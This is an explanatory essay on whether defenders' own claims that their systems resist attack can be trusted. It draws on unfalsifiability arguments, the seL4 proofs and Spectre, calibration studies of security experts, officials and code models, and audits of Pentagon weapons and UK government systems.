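# How reliable are defenders' own judgments that their systems resist attack

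## What a claim of security asserts, and why it is hard to check

Computer security is the work of protecting information and machines from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. A defender is anyone responsible for a system's security, including its builders, its security staff and the managers who vouch for it. An attacker is anyone who tries to get past the defenders, including teenagers, criminal gangs, intelligence services and the company's employees.

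Defenders constantly judge the security of their own systems, if only to decide what to repair first, and other people rely on those judgments. A hospital that buys software, or an insurer that covers the hospital, can rarely inspect the code or read the incident logs, so it asks the supplier whether the system would withstand an attack. The answer is a self-assessment, a judgment of a system's security by the organisation that owns it. The people who give it know the system best, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. Whether to believe them depends partly on their character and competence, and partly on how much anyone could know about the system's security.

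Defenders usually start from a threat model, a list of the attackers and routes of attack they intend a defence to withstand. A bank might list thieves who guess customers' passwords and clerks who abuse their access, but leave out a foreign army that seizes the building. If the bank resists an attack missing from the list, it does so by luck.

To find out whether the defence works, the bank can hire people to attack it. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope and time. *CHECK penetration testing*, a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says testers try to breach "some, or all" of a system's security. *Penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says they typically work "under specific constraints". A red team imitates a real attacker with a specific target,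 such as one file, and usually gives most of the staff no warning, so the exercise tests how staff respond as well as the technical defences. NIST's *red team* entry says the aim is to improve security by demonstrating the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders.

Either exercise produces a list of the ways into the system that the testers found, but nobody knows which ones they missed. It is also hard to determine a test's coverage, the share of the system's weaknesses that it could have found.

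### What the word "secure" leaves out

In IEEE's interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of someone who insists that a computer is "really locked down" and that the best security people think it impenetrable. A listener learns very little from this claim, because the speaker might mean that a stranger on the internet could not read the files this week, or that no government could ever do so.

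A listener can assess a security claim when the speaker names an asset, a class of attacker, a period and a probability. Suppose a payroll company tells its customers that their data is secure. A version they could assess would be: "There is at least a 95% chance that no outside criminal group with less than a million dollars to spend and no help from an employee will copy the salary database between 1 January and 31 December."

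Each part of the claim makes it more specific. The company has named the salary database, so vandals who deface its website do not refute the claim. It has also named the attacker, so a customer can see that it never promised to keep out an intelligence service or a bribed administrator, which the customer may not have realised. A phrase like "a sufficiently motivated attacker" would not make this clear. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that nobody can argue convincingly that such a condition has been met, because whenever an attack fails, one can always reply that the attacker was not motivated enough. The period sets a date on which the claim can be checked. The probability avoids claiming a certainty that nobody has, and gives people a number to argue about. A customer might well find one bad year in twenty alarming, and would be right to raise it.

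The rewritten claim is less comforting than the original, which is probably one reason companies seldom volunteer it. In the interview, Herley suggests a quick substitute, which is to ask the speaker what evidence would change his mind. Physicists can answer that question about Newton's laws by describing an experiment that would count against them. If a defender cannot describe an event that would count against a system being secure, then calling it secure does not yet claim much.

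### Why failures teach and quiet years do not

Most defenders have no such number or date, and Herley's 2016 paper is about the problem this creates.

1. People who protect something want it to stay safe, so a claim that it is secure is a claim about the future.
2. A prediction that something will happen, with no deadline, can come true but can never turn out false. If someone predicts that a thief will guess a six-character bank password, no number of quiet years refutes him, since the thief may simply not have come yet.
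3. An observer can therefore establish that a system is insecure, by seeing it fail, but no observation establishes that an arbitrary system is secure.
4. To refute the statement "you must do X to be secure", one would have to produce a secure system that does without X. Nobody can identify such a system, so nobody can refute the statement.
5. To refute the statement "X is enough to be secure", one successful attack on a system with X will do.

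Let Y be the set of all systems that will avoid a bad outcome, and X the set of all systems with some protective measure. "X is necessary" means that Y lies inside X, so a counterexample would be a system in Y but outside X. No one can ever find one, because no one can observe that a system belongs to Y. "X is sufficient" means that X lies inside Y, so any system in X that fails is a counterexample, and such failures are easy to recognise. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this does not show whether the password was secure.

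He also has to assume that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. This is reasonable for money missing from an account. It is much less reasonable for copied data, because the owner still has the original, and if the intruder leaves no trace, the defender sees the same evidence as if there had been no intrusion. In such cases, even the claim that an attack could refute may go unrefuted after the attack succeeds.

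Unnecessary protective measures therefore accumulate, because a new attack can always justify adding a measure but nothing can justify removing one. Herley's main example is passwords. In 1978 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended that people mix capitals, digits and special characters into their passwords, on the assumption that users would then choose something close to random. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* recounts that few people tried to check this for three decades, while organisations put great effort into making users comply. Part of the reason was another sensible recommendation from Morris and Thompson, to store passwords only in scrambled form, which hid users' choices from everyone. When researchers finally measured those choices, they found that the composition rules did not have the predicted effect.

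Following all the rules is also impossible. Herley cites a calculation for a person with 100 accounts who gives each a different password of 40 random bits. That person must memorise 4,525 bits, of which 4,000 are for the passwords and about 525 are for which password goes with which account. This is equivalent to learning the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Nobody has a good way to decide which rules to drop, either. Herley points to a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice mattered most.

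A defender who says that his system will hold is claiming that his measures are enough, and an attack can refute that claim. As Herley observes in the interview, a sceptic who answers "no, you are insecure" can never be proved wrong. This asymmetry is no reason to assume that confident defenders are wrong, but it does mean that they discover their mistakes only through failure. Until an attack comes, a defender who is badly mistaken about his system sees the same quiet logs as one who is right, and both may grow more confident at the same rate.

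### Claims with a deadline

The argument does not cover claims with a deadline, an exception Herley makes himself when stating it. The payroll company's claim names a year, so on 31 December its customers can check whether anyone copied the database.

They will not learn much from one year, though. Suppose they are unsure whether the company is as good as it claims, with a 5% chance of a breach each year, or much worse, with a 30% chance. A year without a breach has a 95% chance of happening in the first case and a 70% chance in the second, so it should shift their odds towards the company by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. To rule out an annual risk of 5% or more with the usual 95% confidence, they would need 59 quiet years, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ falls below 0.05. For a risk of 1%, they would need 299. Even these figures apply only if the system and its attackers stay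 the same throughout and someone would notice a breach.

Anyone who claims a system is secure also assumes that someone has tried to break it. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that a system nobody has a reason to attack may only appear secure. His opening example is the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, where one contestant, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. The makers of those browsers had decades of defensive research to draw on, and Google had a red team that Böhme describes as widely considered the best in the world. Without the contest, the flaws would presumably have gone unnoticed for longer, and the browsers would have looked safer.

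Back-up defences show the problem more clearly. Herley notes that passengers on a ship without lifeboats have the same voyage as passengers on a ship with them, unless the ship sinks. Similarly, a claim about a back-up defence is testable only if it states the condition under which the defence should make a difference, and only when that condition arises.

Penetration tests and red teams guarantee that somebody tries to break in, and they deliver a result within weeks, so the customer does not have to wait for a real attack. The result shows only whether these testers got in, within the scope and time they were given. If they did, that disproves any claim of security that covers the route they took. If they did not, the customer can conclude that the system will resist next year's criminals only by assuming that those criminals will resemble the testers in skill, patience and freedom of movement.

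So the objection defeats the strong reading of Herley, that no security claim can be tested. But a practical difficulty remains that is nearly as awkward, because a single organisation will almost never see enough years or enough attempts to show whether its 95% figure was right. Checking numbers like that requires pooling the claims of many defenders.

### A proof, and what a processor did to it

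Mathematicians prove universal statements without relying on observation, and a computer program is precise enough to reason about. If someone could prove that no attack works, it would hardly matter that no one can observe that fact directly.

The best-known attempt concerns seL4, a microkernel, or small innermost core of an operating system, that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a rule about information flow. An administrator divides the machine into partitions and sets a policy for which partitions may pass information to which others. Under the theorem, a program in one partition cannot learn another's private contents unless the policy allows it. This is a model of how to state a security claim. The asset is the contents of a partition. The attacker is all the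 software that runs after start-up, and the researchers assume that every piece of it is malicious, works with the others, and knows the code and configuration of the entire system. The claim includes no time period or probability, because the theorem holds for as long as its assumptions do.

The proof builds on an earlier project, which spent about 25 person-years showing that the C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that the code can do only what the specification allows. Murray and colleagues then proved the information-flow property for the specification, which is much simpler than the code. They chose a form of the property that refinement preserves, so it also holds for the code. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified the reasoning. The second proof took roughly another 51 person-months and uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on the kernel for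 years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that dropped its own reference might find out whether another partition still held one. The team closed this leak by assuming that whoever configures the machine keeps spare copies of such references where no partition can delete them.

They also stated that they assumed the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Their model of the machine left out fine-grained timing, and they told readers to deal with timing leaks by other means.

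Then, at the start of 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors going back about two decades. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but on these processors some side effects remain. An attacker's program on the same machine can detect them, typically by timing its own operations, and use them to reconstruct data it has no right to read. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* (2018), the response from the group behind the kernel, said that Meltdown affected seL4 and that a program could use Spectre against the kernel itself. Its answer to whether one program running on seL4 could attack another was "an unequivocal yes". Five days later the project published a new version, seL4 (2018), with mitigations for both flaws on x86 processors, the family that includes Intel's.

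The kernel's confidentiality theorem still holds after Spectre, because Spectre leaks information through timing, which Murray and colleagues had excluded from the proof years before. Böhme cites this as a case in which Spectre violated the kernel's confidentiality guarantee, but that is too strong as an account of the theorem. People wanted the theorem to ensure that secrets stay secret, and Spectre showed that the proven property was too weak for that purpose. Murray and colleagues had themselves listed weak properties among the ways published security proofs fail, along with faulty logic, unrealistic assumptions, and properties that do not mean what people took them to mean.

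seL4 is not an isolated case. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues analyzed two small hardware designs for running sensitive code, both with formal proofs of security. They identified nine assumptions and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

Herley and van Oorschot think this limit is permanent. They see "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving a real-world system invulnerable, and only part of the reason is flawed programming. Deduction also cannot settle whether an actual machine meets a set of assumptions, because that is a matter of fact about the machine. They still value proofs because a proof "concentrates doubt on the assumptions".

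*What the Proofs Assume* is very useful in practice because it shows prospective users of the seL4 kernel where to worry. The proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware and a few other items. The confidentiality proof also assumes that its model captures every relevant channel for leaks, and the developers state that they know it does not. A single bug offers a little evidence that defects are more likely outside what the proofs cover. A release note, seL4 (2025), records that the bug let a program crash the kernel, but only in configurations that the proofs do not cover, and that it survived from version 4.0.0 to version 13.0.0.

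Böhme's answer to the gap between proof and machine is to treat each successful attack as a counterexample. Defenders work out which property or assumption it exposes, correct that, prove the system again, and invite the next attack. The seL4 researchers are doing something like this with timing. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the proof against timing leaks is still under way. It depends on new hardware features, because earlier work found that common processors offer no way to clear some of the state that programs leave behind. He adds that what developers would expect from the kernel's reference manual is "not quite yet what's been proved". Böhme's procedure should make a system harder to attack with every round, but nobody can observe that a given round was the last one needed, so Herley's asymmetry still applies.

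### Honesty, information and confidence

Doubts about a defender's claim often come together, but they are easier to handle separately. A sales director at the payroll company who knows of an unfixed vulnerability and promises safety anyway is dishonest. A security chief who sincerely believes the database is safe, but has never had anyone examine the old server it runs on, is honest but poorly informed. A colleague of hers has examined everything he can, has run one two-week test that found no problems, and puts the chance of a safe year at 99%. He is honest and about as well informed as he could be, but his confidence exceeds his evidence. He is poorly calibrated, meaning that his stated confidence doesn't match how often his judgments prove right. A well-calibrated person who says 90% is right about nine times in ten.

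These failings can occur in any combination. An ignorant defender can be well calibrated if she admits that she would put the odds at fifty-fifty. A claim can also mislead when the defender has done nothing wrong. The seL4 researchers published their assumptions, understood their system about as thoroughly as anyone has understood a kernel, and warned about timing channels years before Spectre. Even so, a customer who heard only that the kernel was "proved secure" would have been badly mistaken in 2018.

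An outsider needs different evidence for each failing. They can detect dishonesty by comparing what the company tells the public with what its staff tell each other. They can judge whether defenders are well informed by looking at who has tested the system, for how long and with what access. Calibration is the hardest to judge, because one claim and one outcome provide almost no evidence of it. Judging it requires many numerical claims and a record of what happened after each.

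## Whether security professionals' confidence matches the facts

Suppose a consultant reviews ten companies and tells each that its system has a 90% chance of getting through the year without a breach. If only six do, rather than about nine, she is overconfident, because her judgments came true less often than she said they would. If she had said 60% and nine had avoided a breach, she would have been underconfident, which is also a form of poor calibration.

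Bad luck is a weak excuse for four of the ten systems failing. If each system really had a 90% chance of resisting attack and the outcomes were independent, six or fewer would hold only about 1.3% of the time. Bad luck is a better excuse if several of the companies run the same software, since a single flaw could then have let attackers into all four.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates as the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The consultant said 90% for each system, so her squared gap is 0.01 for each of the six that held and 0.81 for each of the four that failed. Her score is therefore (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33. If she had said 60% every time, she would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10, or 0.24. Someone who knew nothing about security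 could answer 50% every time and score 0.25, which is also better than the consultant's score.

A good score also requires what psychologists call discrimination, the ability to tell the systems that will hold from those that will fail. Someone who said 60% for all ten systems would have been perfectly calibrated without identifying which four needed repair. Giving 90% to the six that held and 10% to the four that failed would have earned a score of 0.01. People can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated.

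### What studies of security professionals found

When nobody can check an expert's estimates, people look for other signs that the expert is good. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, tested three such signs: agreement with other experts, experience, and self-declared expertise. Across four surveys in different areas of cyber security, they compared 271 subjects' estimates with actual observations. Agreement with other experts had an average correlation of 0.407 with calibration, while experience and self-declared expertise had no significant correlation with it.

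This is a problem for customers, who can easily find out how long a supplier's security chief has been in the job and how expert he thinks he is. To learn whether experts agree, they would have to find several people who know the system and ask them separately. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as they were for three decades about the rules for composing passwords.

*Bias and noise in security risk assessments* (de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2023) reports a 2020–2021 survey of 166 professionals in physical and computer security, recruited through social media, conferences and the researchers' own contacts. More than half said they knew the exact likelihood of security events at least half the time, which the researchers consider impossible for future events. About 68% were confident in their likelihood estimates always or most of the time. A third were confident at least half the time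 even though they said they had exact information only sometimes or never.

The researchers interpret this as a sign of overconfidence, which goes slightly beyond their data. They had no outcomes to compare with the estimates, and a person can reasonably trust an estimate without exact figures behind it. For example, someone can be confident that a risk lies between 10% and 30% without claiming to know very much. The answers do suggest that a lack of information lowers these professionals' confidence less than one might expect.

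The experiments in the same survey are better evidence because their answers can be checked for logical consistency. Half the respondents estimated the chance that someone would steal intellectual property from a pharmaceutical company in the coming year. The other half answered the same question with added details, which for the computer specialists were suspected Chinese attackers, research on COVID-19, and deceptive emails aimed at particular employees. Every theft that fits the detailed description also fits the short one, so the detailed theft cannot be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 57.1% for the short description and 69.6% for the detailed one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

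The effect was inconsistent. Adding details to a second question, about ransomware for the computer specialists and drug smuggling for the others, made almost no difference. In a third question, respondents saw a short and a detailed description of an attack side by side, and 123 of 165 chose the detailed one as more likely. Some of them may have taken the short description to mean that the criminals were after something else, which would make their choice more reasonable. That explanation does not apply to the people who saw only one version of the pharmaceutical question.

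Professionals also disagreed widely. Those who read the short pharmaceutical question gave answers from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If they were all estimating the same risk, their typical error (the root mean square) was at least 26 points, because this error is smallest when the true risk equals the average answer, and it then equals the standard deviation. They may have pictured different companies, since the question included almost no detail about the company. Even so, a customer who asks two security professionals for a number will probably get rather different answers.

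On average, the respondents thought the theft more likely than not, so they do not seem complacent. A person can expect attackers to get in and still be too sure of that judgment. The respondents were also assessing an imaginary company, whose failure would not embarrass them.

In the same survey, more experienced professionals were confident more often and felt less need for further information, although the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.23. Respondents with more formal education were confident less often. Holm and colleagues found that experience does not predict calibration, which, together with the survey's result on experience, suggests that experience increases confidence more than accuracy.

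An earlier experiment partly supports that reading. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), 73 people rated 30 known software vulnerabilities on a standard severity scale, and researchers compared their ratings with the official ones. Nineteen were professionals, typically with six years in security, and the rest were students. Computer-science students without security training were confident in 26% of their assessments, compared with 51% for security students and 48% for professionals. The untrained students also made more mistakes, so their lower confidence was appropriate. But on six of the scale's seven parts, the professionals were not significantly more accurate than the security students. None of the participants had used the scale before, and experience may matter more in familiar work.

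In the master's thesis *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, Chenette used 20 surveys to test whether security professionals forecast cybersecurity events differently from other IT professionals, and could not support the claim that they do. This does not prove that there is no difference, and similar forecasts could be equally good or equally bad. Still, a forecast does not seem to deserve extra trust merely because a security professional made it.

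### National security officials and intelligence analysts

Researchers have far more data on a related profession. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four military colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

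When the officials said a statement was 90% likely to be true, they were right about 57% of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

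The choice of questions probably does not explain the officials' overconfidence. Question writers may favour surprising facts, which make anyone look overconfident, but about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, whose answers nobody knew at the time, and the officials were even more overconfident on those.

Friedman also found that the officials tended to believe whatever statement they were given. He asked some of them how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average estimates should add up to 100% at most, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110% on average. A customer could test a supplier the same way by asking one engineer for the chance that the system will hold for a year and another for the chance that someone will break in during that year. If the answers add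 up to more than 100%, at least one is too high.

The officials answered quickly, with nothing at stake, about subjects that many of them did not work on. Friedman therefore treats the results as a measure of intuition. Judgments made on the job can be quite different, and he cites a study by Mandel and Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts made by a Canadian intelligence unit as part of its work. He suggests that the organisation around the analysts may have overcorrected their natural overconfidence.

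Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, write that intelligence analysts may understate their certainty to avoid blame. Defenders have other incentives. A supplier who tells a customer that a system has a 70% chance of resisting attack may lose the sale, while a security chief who wants a larger budget has a reason to sound worried. Defenders may therefore overstate or understate their systems' security depending on who is asking.

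### What training changes

Friedman tested whether a brief warning could reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, he spent about two minutes telling 689 randomly chosen officials that earlier groups had been overconfident and showing them a graph of the results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 of the 643 officials who did not see the material, but still worse than answering 50% every time. Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to the officials becoming more cautious.

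Kelly and Mandel's study explains why caution alone has drawbacks as well as benefits. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course that included practice questions and feedback. In one task, the analysts judged whether statements about city populations were true and said how sure they were. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% confident contained a city's population.

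The analysts were underconfident about the true-or-false statements, where their confidence was on average 12 percentage points below the share they got right. They were very overconfident about the ranges, which contained the true figure only 56% of the time. Both figures average the tests before and after the course. The course made the ranges much better but made the analysts more underconfident about the true-or-false statements.

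Across both tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 points to 1, partly because overconfidence about ranges now cancelled out underconfidence about statements. The average therefore overstates how well calibrated the analysts had become. Analysts who improved more on one task also did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course had mainly taught people to be less confident, rather than to know when they were likely to be right.

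The study had no untrained group for comparison, and it asked about facts that no one's job depends on, such as the population of Toronto. But its results fit well with Friedman's experiment, in which officials also improved almost entirely by lowering their confidence. Lowering confidence helps people who are overconfident on the question at hand and harms those who are not. Someone therefore has to find out whether defenders are overconfident or underconfident before training them to be less confident or discounting their judgments.

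### Why defenders get poor feedback

Some professionals are very well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel mention meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, all of whom soon learn whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and then makes another forecast. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reports that the psychologist James Shanteau compared situations in which experts were and were not well calibrated, and found that the well-calibrated experts were generally those who regularly learned, in detail, how often they had been wrong. Long experience does not make experts well calibrated without such feedback.

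Defenders get very little feedback on their judgments. Suppose a payroll company's security chief gives her database a 95% chance of getting through the year without a breach. She sees one result a year, nearly always that nothing happened, and even that would be wrong if a theft went undetected. If she does notice a breach, she still cannot tell whether she misjudged the system or the 5% chance she had allowed for came true. If investigators blame an employee who clicked on a link, she can go on believing that her assessment of the database was sound. Experts in many fields likewise blame their mistakes on anything but themselves.

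Years without incident give a defender an excellent record, even though by Herley's argument they cannot show that her system is secure. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes a public contest to forecast cyber security events, such as whether anyone would successfully attack the 2022 men's football World Cup. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions that had an answer, 30 turned out "no". The crowd's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31, while someone who knew nothing and always said "no" would have been right on 30. The crowd scored better than usual for Metaculus, the website that hosted the contest, but the organisers suspected this was partly because so many of the answers were "no".

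Six of the 43 questions could not be settled, in several cases because a company had stopped publishing the necessary statistic, even though the questions had been written so that others could check the answers. A defender's private judgment about her own network is usually much vaguer than these questions.

Near misses are also hard to interpret. Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's password at the payroll company but gives up when the system asks for a code from her phone. The security chief may take this as proof that her defences work, but it may equally mean that only one barrier was left and a more patient intruder would have got past it. In *Persistent Cybersecurity Overconfidence*, Smith, Ganye and colleagues (2026) propose that managers stay overconfident about their organisations' security partly because they mistake such luck for skill. They have designed an experiment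 in which participants run an organisation's security for 12 rounds, dividing a fixed budget and deciding when to escalate. The researchers set the actual risk, so they can compare it with what participants believe. They have published only the design and the results they expect, so the idea remains a plausible hypothesis.

Defenders get quick feedback on some narrower questions. Each month, a company can ask its security team to predict how many staff will click on a fake phishing email, then send the email and count the clicks. The team could plausibly become as well calibrated about clicks as meteorologists are about rain. It is doubtful that this would improve their judgment of the whole system, because the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study who improved on one type of question did not improve on another type about the same cities.

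### People judging their own work

All of these studies asked people about other companies, known vulnerabilities or world affairs. Defenders judge systems they built or look after, so they have better information and more reason to think well of those systems. The closest evidence on judgments of this kind comes from programmers.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. Each wrote two pieces of code that depended on security functions, one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and one without AI. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. The researchers said in advance that they would assess the code's security, and asked after each task whether the developer believed the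 solution was secure. Copilot helped developers write working code but did not significantly improve security, and many developers did not recognise that their finished code was insecure.

These developers were wrong about code they had written within the past two hours, even though they knew someone would check. But the researchers did not require any security knowledge. Also, "yes, it is secure" is not a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score from the answers.

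Other studies of programmers are less clear. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), participants rated their solutions highly for correctness 82% of the time but for security only 58% of the time, so they seem to have known that security was the weaker part. Their security ratings had no significant relationship with their measured scores on one problem, but on the other, participants without Copilot were less confident and also scored lower. *Defying the Odds* (2024), a study of Solana blockchain developers, offers a small counterexample. Researchers compared how developers rated their own knowledge of certain vulnerabilities with how well they explained them in interviews. Five had rated themselves fairly, some underestimated themselves, and only two were slightly overconfident. However, this comparison tested their knowledge of the vulnerabilities, not whether they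 could tell if their own code was free of them.

Developers who let an AI model write code can also ask it whether the code is secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested three models' answers by attacking the code they wrote. GPT-4o-mini produced secure code in only 12% to 15% of cases, and its stated confidence was about 46 percentage points too high. Its Brier score was 0.377 (lower is better), while a constant answer of 14% would have scored about 0.12. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers asked how likely the code was to be secure assuming that it worked, but counted code that did not work as insecure. The three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

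People can also be less careful in practice than their survey answers suggest. Most of the 14 developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. But when they worked with an AI assistant, none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed security problems that nobody had pointed out.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) reports mismatches in both directions between what programmers could explain and what they built. One participant could explain properly how to protect stored passwords but scored 1 out of 7 for his code, while another could not explain it but stored them securely using ready-made software. Some participants said that in a real company a supervisor or a security expert would check their work. If so, an experiment on lone programmers exaggerates how much insecure code companies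 release. It may not if each programmer merely assumes that somebody else is checking.

Companies' security claims usually come from groups, and Friedman notes that group discussion sometimes corrects individual errors and sometimes amplifies them, especially when the members already agree. The surveys and experiments are therefore good reason to give little weight to a defender's confidence, seniority or reputation alone. They do not show how much less to trust a company's statement that its system is secure, because none of the researchers collected such statements and recorded which systems attackers later broke into.

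## How self-assessments compare with inspections and breaches

Auditors have come closer than psychologists to testing defenders' claims about their own systems. They can demand an organisation's self-assessment and then send someone to check it. They rarely ask for probabilities and often keep the details secret, so nobody can compute a Brier score from their findings. But the self-assessments cover real systems and come from the people who built them or were responsible for them.

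### American weapons, 2012 to 2017

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) compares Pentagon officials' beliefs about the security of their weapons with the results of test attacks on them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, read reports of security tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from nine of the offices that manage weapons programmes.

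Many of these officials said their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security test. Their evidence was the controls they had put in place, such as firewalls and rules about who may open which files. Officials at one defence agency were confident but could offer only a list of controls and no test results. Several officials thought weapons were safer than other systems because they typically had no direct connection to the internet.

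Test teams found vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten the mission in nearly every weapon they attacked. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with the factory passwords unchanged, so the testers looked them up on the internet.

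A Pentagon test official objected to measuring security by how long a password takes to crack, since a determined enemy could spend months on a system and would hardly care whether that step took hours or days. The objection is fair, but the password cracked in nine seconds is still evidence about the defenders, because anyone who had looked for weak passwords would have found it.

One of the tests shows why a list of controls is weak evidence that a system resists attack. The system tested limited each user to the permissions for their role, so it could have passed that item on a checklist. But it sent internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password from the network and log in as the administrator.

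The weapons' operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". One system's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it. When testers forced another system to reboot, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal, so they could have truthfully reported that they knew of no attack.

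Some officials who had received bad test results dismissed them as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency countered that real attackers have more time and money than a test team, and that the extra information lets testers imitate a moderate to advanced attacker. Their argument seems stronger. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The officials would have a stronger case if the successful attacks had depended on secret design documents, but some used factory passwords, which an attacker can look up without those documents.

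We cannot calculate from this how often a confident official was wrong. The auditors did not choose the nine offices at random, and for secrecy they did not publish which official had said what about which weapon. Some of the confident officials ran systems that nobody had tested, and those may have been secure. Still, if nearly every tested weapon had serious vulnerabilities, many of the confident officials were probably wrong, because they could all have been right only if they happened to run the few exceptions or the untested systems.

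Other offices knew about their weaknesses but had not fixed them. One test team found that an office had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same ones to take control of the system again. Officials said they had identified a solution but blamed a contractor for the failure to implement it.

One weapon did keep out remote attackers satisfactorily, but not insiders or people with physical access, such as a visitor touring a ship. Officials who had claimed only that it resisted remote attackers would have been right, which is a good reason for self-assessments to state which attackers they cover.

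### What the Pentagon has found since

Those tests are now about a decade old, and newer results are somewhat better. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of weapons, calls a system survivable if it could withstand the threats it would meet in combat. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in the year to September 2025. It judged two more partially survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyber attack. Over the previous nine years it had judged 40 of 132 survivable, or 30%.

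The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of progress. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, six or more of twelve would pass about 12% of the time. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and survivability covers physical attack as well as hacking. Cyber security testers couldn't test every system thoroughly, because some networks were off-limits to them.

Results from particular exercises are more mixed. After 49 assessments in the 2022 financial year, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that defenders could do better with even a partial version of "zero trust", in which a network treats every user and device as suspect. It also reported that the Pentagon had too few people and resources to imitate hostile states properly. The next year, according to DOT&E, relatively simple attacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions, so the officials who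 had taken comfort in having no internet connection may have been less safe than they thought.

Some important systems have not yet been judged either way. US Cyber Command runs the American military's operations in cyberspace, but DOT&E reports that there are too few data to evaluate whether the command's main collection of systems could continue its mission under attack.

Independent checks may also become rarer. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the testing office to cut staff and drop functions that the law does not require (GAO, 2026). With fewer outside testers, Congress would have to rely more on what a weapon's own managers say about it.

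### Departments that grade themselves

The British government has tried self-assessment with and without a check. From 2018, its central security group asked departments to grade themselves each year against a set of minimum standards, and nobody verified the answers. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, describes the resulting data as "limited and subjective" in *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

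In April 2023 the government introduced GovAssure. According to *Government cyber resilience*, a department first sets out its essential services and the threats they face, then chooses which critical computer systems to assess. It grades those systems and supplies evidence for the grades. An independent assessor reviews the grades and evidence and writes a final report. The department agrees a plan of improvements with the central security group.

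In the first round, 35 departments graded 72 systems, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. The results showed significant gaps, with several basic controls weak across departments, including keeping track of equipment, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack. The security group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

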